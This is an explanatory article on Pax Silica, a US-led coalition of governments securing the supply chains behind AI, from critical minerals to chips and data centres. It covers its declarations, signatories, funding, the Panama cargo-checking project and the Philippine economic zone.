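# Pax Silica: the US-led coalition on AI, semiconductor and critical-mineral supply chains

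## Why the United States created Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition of governments, led by the US State Department, that works to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in Washington on 12 December 2025, when the United States and six partners signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a short, non-binding text. By August 2026 the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. The name combines *pax*, Latin for "peace" (as in Pax Romana), with silica, the mineral used to make silicon.

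American officials created Pax Silica because they thought the AI industry depended on too few suppliers, above all on China.

### From mineral to data centre

The processors that Nvidia sells for training AI models are made mainly of silicon, which refiners extract from quartz and wafer makers, the largest of them Japanese, slice into thin discs. Silicon is plentiful, but AI servers and chip factories also need much smaller amounts of scarce materials. Gallium goes into the power electronics that feed a server, and germanium into the optical fibre that connects it to others. The processor contains almost no rare earths, a group of 17 metals, but the factory that makes it cannot run without them. Yttrium coatings protect the chambers where plasma etches the wafer, and rare-earth magnets drive the motors that position it. Several countries, including Australia, mine the ores, but most of the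 refining, which separates and purifies the metals, happens in China.

Nvidia designs the processor in the United States but owns no chip factory. To print the design on a silicon wafer, a manufacturer needs lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto it. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts this as a bottleneck for the whole industry. Makers of other chipmaking tools are spread across more countries. Singapore makes about a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment and a tenth of its chips, according to *America's next top alliance*, an International Intrigue newsletter on the coalition's first members.

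Fabrication, which turns the wafer into working circuits, is done mostly in Taiwan. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. A processor also needs fast memory beside it. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of this memory, and the American firm Micron is the third-largest supplier. Packaging, also done mostly in Taiwan, then joins the processor and memory on a single base. The finished part goes into a server in a data centre, which may use as much electricity as a city. The Gulf states matter at this last step because they have energy as well as money to invest.

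Nearly every step in the supply chain depends on a handful of companies, often in one country. Most of those countries are American allies or close partners. The US government worries most about chip fabrication, because much of it happens in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and about mineral refining, because China does most of it.

### China's minerals and the controls of 2025

China mines around 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90% of them and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy and minerals. Two decades ago it made about half of the world's magnets. China's refining share may have slipped slightly since that report. The *Executive summary* (2026) of the IEA's yearly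 minerals outlook found that refining became more concentrated in 2025 for most minerals, with rare earths the notable exception. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, adds that new rare-earth refining outside China is still small and that worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9% last year.

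A government can turn a large market share into political leverage by controlling who may buy. In 2024 China generally banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony that could have both military and civilian uses. In April 2025 it began to require case-by-case licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production, according to IEA findings reported by the trade outlet Enlit.

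On 9 October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry went much further, adding five more rare earths to the list, along with refining equipment and technology and some materials for lithium batteries. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done with foreign-made chips. The new rules were the most direct threat to the chip industry so far, because the ministry said it would review licences for advanced chip production case by case. According to Enlit, the IEA estimated that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

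That enforcement has not begun. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year on 7 November 2025 (Chen and Woo, 2025, *China announces one year suspension of expanded rare earth export controls*). On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in November 2025. It has now extended that suspension to 27 January 2027 but still bans sales to the American military, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*).

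China's pause on export controls covers only some of its 2025 measures. The suspended announcements listed in the law firm Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* all date from October. The April licensing of seven rare earths remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a short brief from a news blog. American officials are unhappy with how the truce works in practice. In late November 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg Television that any longer truce depended on China shipping rare earths in the volume and at the pace the United States needs, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

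The controls have raised prices for buyers outside China. The IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Investors still have reason to hesitate over building refineries elsewhere, even though the price gap should in principle pay for them. A refinery takes years to build, the truce now runs for two months at a time, and prices could collapse if Chinese supply returns. Pax Silica's founder set out to solve roughly this problem.

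### Helberg's argument

Jacob Helberg became under secretary of state for economic affairs in October 2025 and launched Pax Silica two months later. He had previously worked at Google, advised the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings Silicon Valley investors and engineers together with members of Congress. He had also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and written *The Wires of War*, a book about the contest with China over technology.

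Helberg made his case most fully in a speech on 29 January 2026, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He argued that Washington had for years assumed that trade would make the world more stable and that supply chains were a purely commercial matter. He said China's export controls had shown otherwise and that "dependency is being used as a leash". The United States, he argued, had to win what he called the AI race on three fronts: making the best technology, getting the most countries to use it, and securing the supplies that both depend on. Without secure supplies, he said, chip shortages and delays in building data centres would hurt the other two efforts.

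Helberg divided the coalition's work into membership, policy and projects. Membership meant bringing in countries with specific strengths, then setting up working groups around those strengths. Singapore, for instance, has some of the most advanced ports in the world, and Helberg wanted to copy its methods.

Policy was more delicate. The partners would need to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Helberg's example was a partner whose biggest port turned out to belong to a foreign military. The partners would also need to act together against dumping, the sale of goods abroad at artificially low prices. Helberg said that one country, which he did not name at that point, has long driven down the price of a commodity whenever a competitor appears. If he is right, no single government can fix the problem by paying for a refinery, because the refinery will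 lose its customers as soon as it opens. Several large markets would have to protect it at once, which is probably the best argument for a coalition.

Helberg wanted private companies to build the projects while governments cleared obstacles and offered incentives. Two or three countries would start with a pilot, and the coalition would scale up whatever worked. He emphasized logistics, including AI systems that would predict shortages and reroute supplies.

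Helberg said that the member economies together held roughly 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but added "I think". Nine governments had signed by then, and Taiwan was not among them. China and Taiwan together have about two fifths of world capacity, so the figure only makes sense if it counts every economy except China. Helberg also insisted that Pax Silica was an "America strategy" and not a China strategy, although *Trump enlists 5 allies to counter China on rare earths and tech* (Kine, 2025) reported that he had told POLITICO before the launch that it would rival China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. A plan to reduce dependence can fit both descriptions, but China is plainly the supplier the United States wants to depend on less.

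At a press briefing in mid-December 2025, days after the administration approved sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China, Helberg was asked how selling such chips to the main rival of the United States fit with building a coalition to secure the chip supply chain. He answered that winning required both "the best innovation and the most diffusion", and that the administration had "struck the right balance", according to the Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. At Hudson he conceded that every export carries some risk of losing the technological lead, and said that officials were looking for technical safeguards against leaks. International Intrigue guesses that he reconciles the two policies by reasoning that the White House wants China to depend on American chips, while Pax Silica is meant to end American dependence on Chinese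 materials. These aims are compatible, but they assume that China will not end its dependence on American chips.

### The AI Action Plan and the American AI Exports Program

Helberg presented Pax Silica as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan covers faster innovation, more infrastructure at home, and diplomacy. Its section on diplomacy argues that the United States should sell its whole range of AI technology to any country willing to join an American-led AI alliance, since buyers would otherwise turn to rivals. In return, it calls on allies to adopt export controls that match American ones and not to sell China what American companies may not. If allies decline, the plan suggests using tariffs and applying American law to foreign-made goods to make them comply.

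Trump signed an executive order the same day to set up the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs. Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages for sale abroad. Each package must include chips, servers and cloud services, systems that prepare data, AI models, security measures, and applications for specific uses such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants. The Commerce Department selects priority packages in consultation with other departments. The groups behind those packages can then seek government loans, guarantees, equity investment and technical assistance through a group that the secretary of state chairs, but they must still comply with export controls.

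The Commerce Department uses the programme to help American companies find customers for finished AI systems, while the State Department uses the coalition to try to make sure those companies can get the materials and parts they need. The two efforts overlap because access to American technology is one of the main things Washington can offer a government in return for joining the coalition.

Earlier American coalitions had addressed parts of the same problem. The Biden administration started the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 to steer public and private money into mines and refineries. Helberg told reporters that it had consisted mainly of buyers of minerals, whereas Pax Silica would bring in the countries and companies that make and run the chip supply chain. This somewhat overstates the difference, since Australia, a major mining country, belonged to both, as did Japan, South Korea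 and Britain. Some minerals diplomacy also remained separate from Pax Silica. In February 2026 the Trump administration unveiled another minerals forum, FORGE, together with coordinated price floors, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026).

The "Chip 4" talks, also from 2022, brought together the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They covered only semiconductors and never got much beyond meetings, partly because South Korean memory makers had large factories in China and the South Korean government feared retaliation. Pax Silica is far broader, covering everything from mines to AI models. However, Taiwan was a full participant in Chip 4 but not in the first Pax Silica summit.

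### The first summit, 12 December 2025

Helberg chaired the summit in Washington. Eight governments attended besides the United States: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, came as guests.

Seven governments signed the Declaration that day: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. The Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign; both joined in 2026. Three of the signatories published the list of seven within two days: Japan in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025), Australia in its Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and Singapore in a statement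 from its digital ministry, MDDI (2025).

Press accounts differ from this list of signatories. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands and the UAE, apparently because it counts everyone who attended as a signatory. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, leaves out Israel. Kine, writing before the ceremony, left out Britain.

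Elcano puts the signing on 11 December, and a photo caption in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* describes Helberg and Japan's ambassador signing the Declaration that day. Japan's foreign ministry says that the two countries signed a separate joint statement before the summit, with the phrase "on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit" in its title. The caption writer almost certainly mistook this joint statement for the Declaration.

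Besides signing the Declaration, the participants discussed joint projects in data networks, chips, advanced manufacturing, logistics, mineral refining and energy. Taiwan's status drew the most questions afterwards. The State Department had left it off the list of participants in a press release the day before, then credited it with "guest contributions" in a fact sheet. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025), Helberg told reporters that Taiwan had taken part in the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, and that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei. When asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he requested "a little bit of room" for private conversations. He said he expected several new members to sign in the first quarter of 2026.

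## What governments sign, and who has signed

Governments join Pax Silica by signing a legally non-binding text of fewer than 500 words. In 2026 the United States offered its partners two more texts, one in June on AI policy and one in November on protecting technology. Each text has different signatories, and press reports sometimes conflate the three texts.

### The Declaration

Australia's Department of Industry published the full Declaration the day after the signing. The opening paragraphs state shared beliefs and create no obligations. In them, the signatories "recognize" that a reliable supply chain is indispensable to economic security, and "believe" that AI will bring growth and raise demand for energy, minerals and manufacturing.

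In the practical part, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on eight layers of the technology supply chain: software applications and platforms, frontier foundation models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), data networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, mineral refining and processing, and energy. The list is explicitly open-ended, and it lets almost any country claim a place in the coalition, whether it makes chips, runs a port or has gas to sell. The list doesn't include mining, perhaps because China's hold is strongest in refining.

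The signatories also "intend" to cooperate on investment security, meaning the rules by which governments screen foreign investors and can stop a rival state from buying a port or a maker of chip tools. The Declaration never uses "shall", the word diplomats use for a binding duty. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website, *Pax Silica Declaration*, has "enhancing" investment security where the Australian copy has "cooperating on". The Lithuanian wording is slightly stronger, since two governments can cooperate by exchanging information without changing their screening laws. It may be a revision for later members. Neither version sets a standard for screening laws.

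On trade, the signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against "non-market practices", an expression Western officials generally use for Chinese industrial policy when they would rather not name China. The Declaration gives two examples of such practices, dumping and overcapacity, which means factories able to make far more than buyers want. Judged by Helberg's own argument, this is the weakest part of the text. To protect new refineries together, governments would have to agree on a tariff, a price floor or a promise to buy. The Declaration contains none of these, and "as appropriate" allows each government to do nothing.

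The wording on sensitive technologies is just as careful. The signatories "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" that keep such technologies, and critical infrastructure, out of the wrong hands. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own export controls, although the AI Action Plan had called on allies to match the American ones. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the Declaration under "export licensing requirement". That is a mistake, or at least premature, because the Declaration does not require any company to obtain a licence.

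The signatories use the word "will" about their own conduct only once, when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of technology behind the AI economy. This is probably the most attractive sentence in the Declaration for a government that wants Nvidia chips. But the signatories say only that they will try, the Declaration does not define a trusted partner, and American export law still applies to every sale.

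The founding document names no country, not even China, and refers to "excessive dependencies", a milder phrase than the State Department's "coercive dependencies". It sets no targets, such as a share of refining to move out of China by a given year, and creates no budget, secretariat, or rules for joining or leaving. It addresses the risks of AI itself in half a sentence, which recognizes that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity. The signatories do not agree to test AI models, report accidents or limit what models can do.

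A signatory could therefore keep buying all its rare earths from China, and selling China whatever its own laws allow, without breaching the Declaration. It could also join a rival organization. Kazakhstan and Singapore, both signatories, belong to the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

One clear advantage of a text this loose is speed. A government can usually sign it without asking parliament to ratify it, and the number of signatories rose from seven to 14 in five months.

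### New members and the second summit

Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. Helberg emphasized that Israel and Qatar, which are deeply hostile to each other, had now signed the same document. In February he told Jewish Insider that they had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", as the outlet recalled in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). His claim reads a good deal into the Declaration, since Israel and Qatar signed a month apart and the text creates no obligations between them.

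India's absence from the first summit was more awkward for Washington. The opposition Congress party attacked Prime Minister Narendra Modi over it the next day, and commentators asked why a country with a growing semiconductor industry, already a partner of the United States in other technology projects, was not in the coalition. In early February 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, attended a meeting on critical minerals convened by US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. India signed the Declaration on 20 February, ten weeks after the launch, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in New Delhi (Lokmat Times, 2026). Joining late seems to have done India little harm, since it was one of only ten governments to sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

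Sweden joined in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May. The largest group joined around the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department hosted in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Helberg chaired it again, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took part. This time company representatives joined some of the sessions, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Investors also came, looking for business in the partner countries. At the summit, Helberg announced several projects and a first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE.

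On the opening day Helberg said the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to sign that week. The Commission signed on behalf of the EU. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had shortly before adopted a package of measures that included a second Chips Act. Several member states have also signed in their own names, but France and Spain have not.

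### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. It is more about AI policy than supply chains and does not mention Pax Silica by name, so a government could sign it without joining the coalition. Lithuania did so in June, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą DI srityje* (2026). In September its foreign minister said that it still planned to join the Declaration, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

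Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Regulation is the first of its shared priorities. The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and promote investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which builders, start-ups, workers and others can "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI. Testing here means developers' freedom to try out their products, not a requirement to check models for dangers before release. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the statement.

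MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), a summary from a regulatory news service, describes the signatories as committing to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". That fairly describes the direction the State Department wants partners to take, but it overstates what they signed. The signatories do not promise to repeal or delay any law, nor do they criticize strict regulation. A government with a demanding AI law could sign and argue that the law is what makes AI "trusted". The declaration is more likely to matter in domestic debates, where an official or company opposed to a new rule can now point out that the government has endorsed "pro-growth" regulation.

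The remaining priorities describe the supply-chain programme in more detail than the Declaration does. The signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals, skilled workforces and semiconductors. They want venture capital to cross borders more easily, and they intend to help companies invest in data centres and get more access to compute. They favour both closed AI models and open ones, whose developers publish the underlying files for others to run.

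They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, meaning the full range of technologies from chips to applications. This resembles the American AI Exports Program but puts more emphasis on joint supply. "Jointly" and "our" leave room for packages that include Korean memory or Nordic telecoms equipment, which gives allied companies a reason to want their governments involved. But the governments have agreed only to explore such exports, and have not yet agreed on who would supply what.

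### Counting the signatories

The table below lists the signatories of the Declaration, mostly by the dates that the governments themselves or the State Department announced.

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
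| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| 23 June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece | 17 |
| 26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 25 |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 26 |
| June 2026 | Netherlands (joined, but may not have signed) | not counted |

The Netherlands' status is the hardest to establish. The country attended the first summit as a non-signing partner, but some lists wrongly date its membership from that month. In June 2026 the Dutch government agreed to join despite a dispute with Washington over ASML's exports. Helberg then said it had officially joined, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member.

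The published totals, however, add up only if the Netherlands is left out. Helberg gave a total of 22 at the summit, which is the earlier 14 plus the EU, Germany, Greece and the five countries due to sign that week. Including the Netherlands would have made it 23. The State Department's list of 26 June had ten new countries, according to MLex, and the table also has ten for that week, excluding the EU, which is not a country. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the EU after the summit, which also matches. So does ITIF's figure of 25, although ITIF dates it to August, by which time Italy had signed. Most likely, the State Department treats the Netherlands as a member but does not count it as a signatory. This makes little practical difference, since a signature creates no legal duties.

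Estonia's status is also uncertain. Its foreign minister welcomed "the Pax Silica agreement" on 26 June, and Estonia is sometimes described both as an observer and as having signed "the declaration". It more probably signed the AI Opportunity Statement, as Lithuania did. Counting Estonia as a signatory of the Declaration would put the total one above the published figures.

Taiwan has not signed the Declaration, but Bean lists it as part of the grouping, separately from the 24 countries. Canada, a guest at the first summit, has not signed either. Bean reports that critics think leaving out Canada and Mexico makes the membership inconsistent, and no obvious principle admits Paraguay but not Canada. Bahrain is not on The National's list or the list of governments that signed in San Francisco. Qatar and the UAE appear to be the only Gulf states in the coalition.

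The list may grow further. Besides Lithuania's plan to join, the American envoy Sergio Gor invited Bangladesh on 1 August.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The Declaration of December 2025 left "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" undefined. Helberg had said in January that the partners would need to agree on what these terms covered, and ten governments did so on 15 November 2026 at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's press release, as relayed in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" supply chains, where the earlier texts used "AI". The new term seems to refer to the same supply chains.

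The new definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that the supply chains need. A technology counts as sensitive if harm could follow when a hostile actor steals it, buys it or obtains it through an illegal transfer. The harm may be a military or intelligence advantage, a risk to national or economic security, or "undue economic leverage". Export controls have traditionally dealt mainly with military uses, so the economic leverage test goes considerably further. For example, a cheap method of refining gallium could meet this test even if it had no military use.

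Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support these supply chains and essential services, including ports, terminals, transport and energy networks, communications, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system qualifies if disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through it could seriously harm a country's economy or essential services. Helberg's example of a partner's main port controlled by a foreign military would clearly qualify, and the software that schedules the port's cranes might too.

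Almost anything in the eight layers of the original Declaration could fall under one definition or the other. The participants agreed on the kinds of things to protect but did not specify which machines, materials or ports. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), points out that they have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system for restricting exports to China. The hardest negotiations are still to come, because governments usually disagree over particular items.

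The signatories went further than before in describing protection as a joint responsibility, affirming that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". The wording resembles that of a defence pact, but no participant has to come to another's aid. They also called for stronger enforcement, but again of national policies.

Five proposed working groups are to turn this into practical cooperation:

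- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of "SI" in important sectors of the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- "SI" security and resilience

If the groups meet regularly, they will be the closest thing the coalition has to permanent institutions. The innovation group would continue the work of the June statement. The security and resilience group could in principle address the dangers of AI models themselves, but the State Department's account of the text does not mention testing or limiting models.

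The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives the same list. These were also the first ten governments to sign the original Declaration. None of those that joined from March onwards signed, so the absence of the EU and its members may simply reflect who was invited to a retreat for founders.

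According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week, although some EU members feared that Washington's proposed rules were too broad. The four do not appear to have signed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 25 November, still referred to the United States and nine participants. So did *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by the little-known American news site Bureaucracy Times on 3 December. Both articles were describing the original ceremony and could have missed a later signature, but four European signatures would have been a considerable success for Helberg, and the State Department would have had every reason to announce them.

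## Projects, money and Gulf access to American chips

The Declaration has no budget, so the coalition's practical work depends on separate projects, each with its own funding. In early December 2026, most of these projects were still plans. The largest deals between the United States and coalition members are the sales of AI chips to the Gulf, which began before Pax Silica existed.

### The concierge service and the Pax Silica Fund

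In February 2026 the State Department announced a "concierge" service for foreign buyers of American AI hardware, alongside the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program. A buyer who wants a few thousand Nvidia processors has to find a supplier, agree on a price and often wait for an American export licence. A concierge could help with the paperwork, but only the Commerce Department can issue the licence, so the service is probably most useful to buyers the US government already trusts.

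The Pax Silica Fund is meant to finance mines, factories and infrastructure. On 23 March 2026 Helberg said that the United States would contribute $250 million to a consortium of investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). He named Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's state-owned Temasek and the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala as participants, and said the group would bring together up to $1 trillion in assets under management. That figure covers everything the investors manage, including shares and property, and they have not promised to put $1 trillion into supply chains.

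Three days later the State Department announced the Fund, almost certainly with the same $250 million. It said only that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Before an American agency can spend money, Congress has to appropriate it and the agency has to obligate it, usually by signing a grant or contract.

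Congress has already appropriated at least some of the money, for an existing fund. The State Department's call for proposals, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), says that the Fund includes appropriations from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created under the CHIPS Act of 2022. It is much less clear whether the department has spent any of it. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records, as of 17 November, how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had obligated or paid out.

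Even if the department spends the full amount, the money will not buy much on its own. Australia's government has agreed to lend A$1.65 billion for a single rare-earth refinery. The Fund can make much difference only if it persuades the consortium's members to invest far more than the US government does.

### Checking a shipment in Panama

One project that draws on the Fund is a system for checking cargo in Panama. Helberg announced it as PAX Pass in June 2026, though it is named "Silicon Highway" in the call for proposals. It is meant to speed up shipments of chips, servers and minerals from trusted companies so that customs officers can concentrate on suspicious cargo.

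Suppose a company sends a container of AI servers from South Korea to Costa Rica through Panama. It files the usual customs data, including the ship's manifest, and can add documents such as the invoice. An AI system compares the documents and scores the shipment for risk. If the invoice lists 200 servers but the weight on the manifest fits 300, the system alerts the customs, tax and port authorities.

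Next, ideally early in the journey, staff X-ray and photograph the cargo, and AI models compare the images with the declared contents, looking for the wrong goods, quantities or densities. If everything matches, the company can join a register of trusted shippers, and customs authorities can send its goods through a "Fast Lane". Each handover, from the freight facility to the destination port, adds a cryptographically signed entry to a log. Anyone checking the log can see who signed each entry and whether someone has altered it since.

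A signature does not prove that an entry is true, so the system still depends on good inspections. It also does little to stop a buyer from reselling a server months after it clears customs, although Malay Mail (2026) connects the project with American efforts to stop third countries from passing advanced chips to China. The State Department wants to track credentials through to "end-use deployment", but the log it describes ends at the port.

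The department also wants an alternative to a rival's "national transportation and logistics platform". That platform is almost certainly LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed system that collects shipping data from ports around the world.

Helberg described the project as a $50 million foreign assistance package for Panama, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). However, only American companies, non-profits and universities can apply, so much of the money would probably go to American software developers. The State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants adds that the $50 million must also cover a second phase in other countries. The candidates include Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, none of which has signed the Declaration.

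Applications closed on 20 August, and the State Department planned to start work on 30 September, "pending availability of funds". Bureaucracy Times could not verify a winner by mid-November. The department's online listing shows expected funding of $0, although the field may not have been filled in.

Panama may already be getting a similar system. In August 2025, the American company BigBear.ai and a local partner announced a commercial cargo platform there that checks identities, vehicles and container seals, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026). When an applicant asked whether the government project would build on this platform, the State Department replied only that the new system should integrate with existing commercial ones. There is no evidence that BigBear.ai applied or received special treatment.

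The department has yet to settle some important safeguards. An applicant that also runs a freight business could end up scoring its competitors' cargo. The applicant must disclose this conflict, but the department will decide on remedies only when it makes an award. The department also has not published a full procedure for shippers to appeal when the AI flags their goods by mistake.

The coalition's training project, Foundry School, is a partnership with Stanford University to develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum that universities in other member countries could eventually use.

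### The Philippine industrial zone

The most ambitious project is a 4,000-acre (1,620-hectare) "economic security zone" in New Clark City, north of Manila, on part of a former American military reservation. The Philippines set the land aside when it joined Pax Silica in April 2026. Companies there would process critical minerals, make semiconductors and run AI-driven factories, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Philippines is one of the world's largest nickel miners but exports most of its ore unprocessed, and the government wants more of the better-paid work that comes after mining.

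The Bases Conversion and Development Authority, a state body that redevelops former military bases, owns the land. It is charging no rent for two years and will negotiate later rates separately. Helberg told Reuters that the two governments also have two years to agree on how the zone will work (Interaksyon, *US, Philippines to reach deal on economic security zone*, 2026). Philippine officials expect to break ground before 2028 (Ayeng, *Clark AI hub seen breaking ground before 2028*, 2026). In June, Helberg announced plans for another zone, in Kazakhstan, to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider.

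#### The dispute over American law

In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the Philippine zone would operate under American common law and that American personnel would have diplomatic immunity, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity*. That immunity would prevent Philippine courts from trying them, even for serious crimes.

Reporters raised the subject when Helberg visited the site on 18 May. BCDA's president, Joshua Bingcang, confirmed that Washington had asked for these terms. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he told GMA News, adding that the zone would be a regular business contract. Helberg declined to discuss the negotiations. He argued that investors needed rules that would survive a change of government in either country, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub*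 (2026).

A week later Helberg denied that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity. He wrote on X that reports had taken his remarks out of context and that he had meant legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson later declined to address the contradiction with Bingcang's account. Bingcang is probably right about the request, since his account matches the earlier newspaper report and the department did not directly dispute it. But he had a political reason to emphasize the refusal. Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026) reports that even the main Philippine business chamber supported it.

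Manila seems to have won the argument, since the American proposal now excludes both diplomatic immunity and exemption from local jurisdiction, according to *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance* (Munoz, 2026). Munoz, a Philippine Army officer, thinks existing Philippine law on economic zones can meet Washington's security concerns. For instance, BCDA could build its own utilities in a zone and protect them with US-vetted cybersecurity systems.

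#### Power, jobs and land

Electricity may be a harder problem than the law. Munoz puts the zone's needs at 5,000 megawatts, more than a third of current peak demand on Luzon, the country's main island. Philippine industry also pays about 35% more for power than Vietnamese industry. China's State Grid owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippine grid, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on China. BCDA is working with the Saudi company Acwa on a 500-megawatt solar and storage plant, but that is only a tenth of what the zone would need.

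The Philippine ambassador to Washington has predicted that the zone could create up to 300,000 jobs by 2027 (Oliquino, 2026, *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos*). This is not credible, because construction may not start until that year. The companies on Helberg's tour included Agility Robotics, the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the nuclear start-up Valar Atomics (The Standard, *US Philippines to reach deal on economic security zone*). Munoz thinks most of the American companies on the tour are years away from moving production abroad. He thinks the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, whose chairman also took part, is more promising in the near term, but warns that electronics assembly creates many jobs and relatively little profit for the host country.

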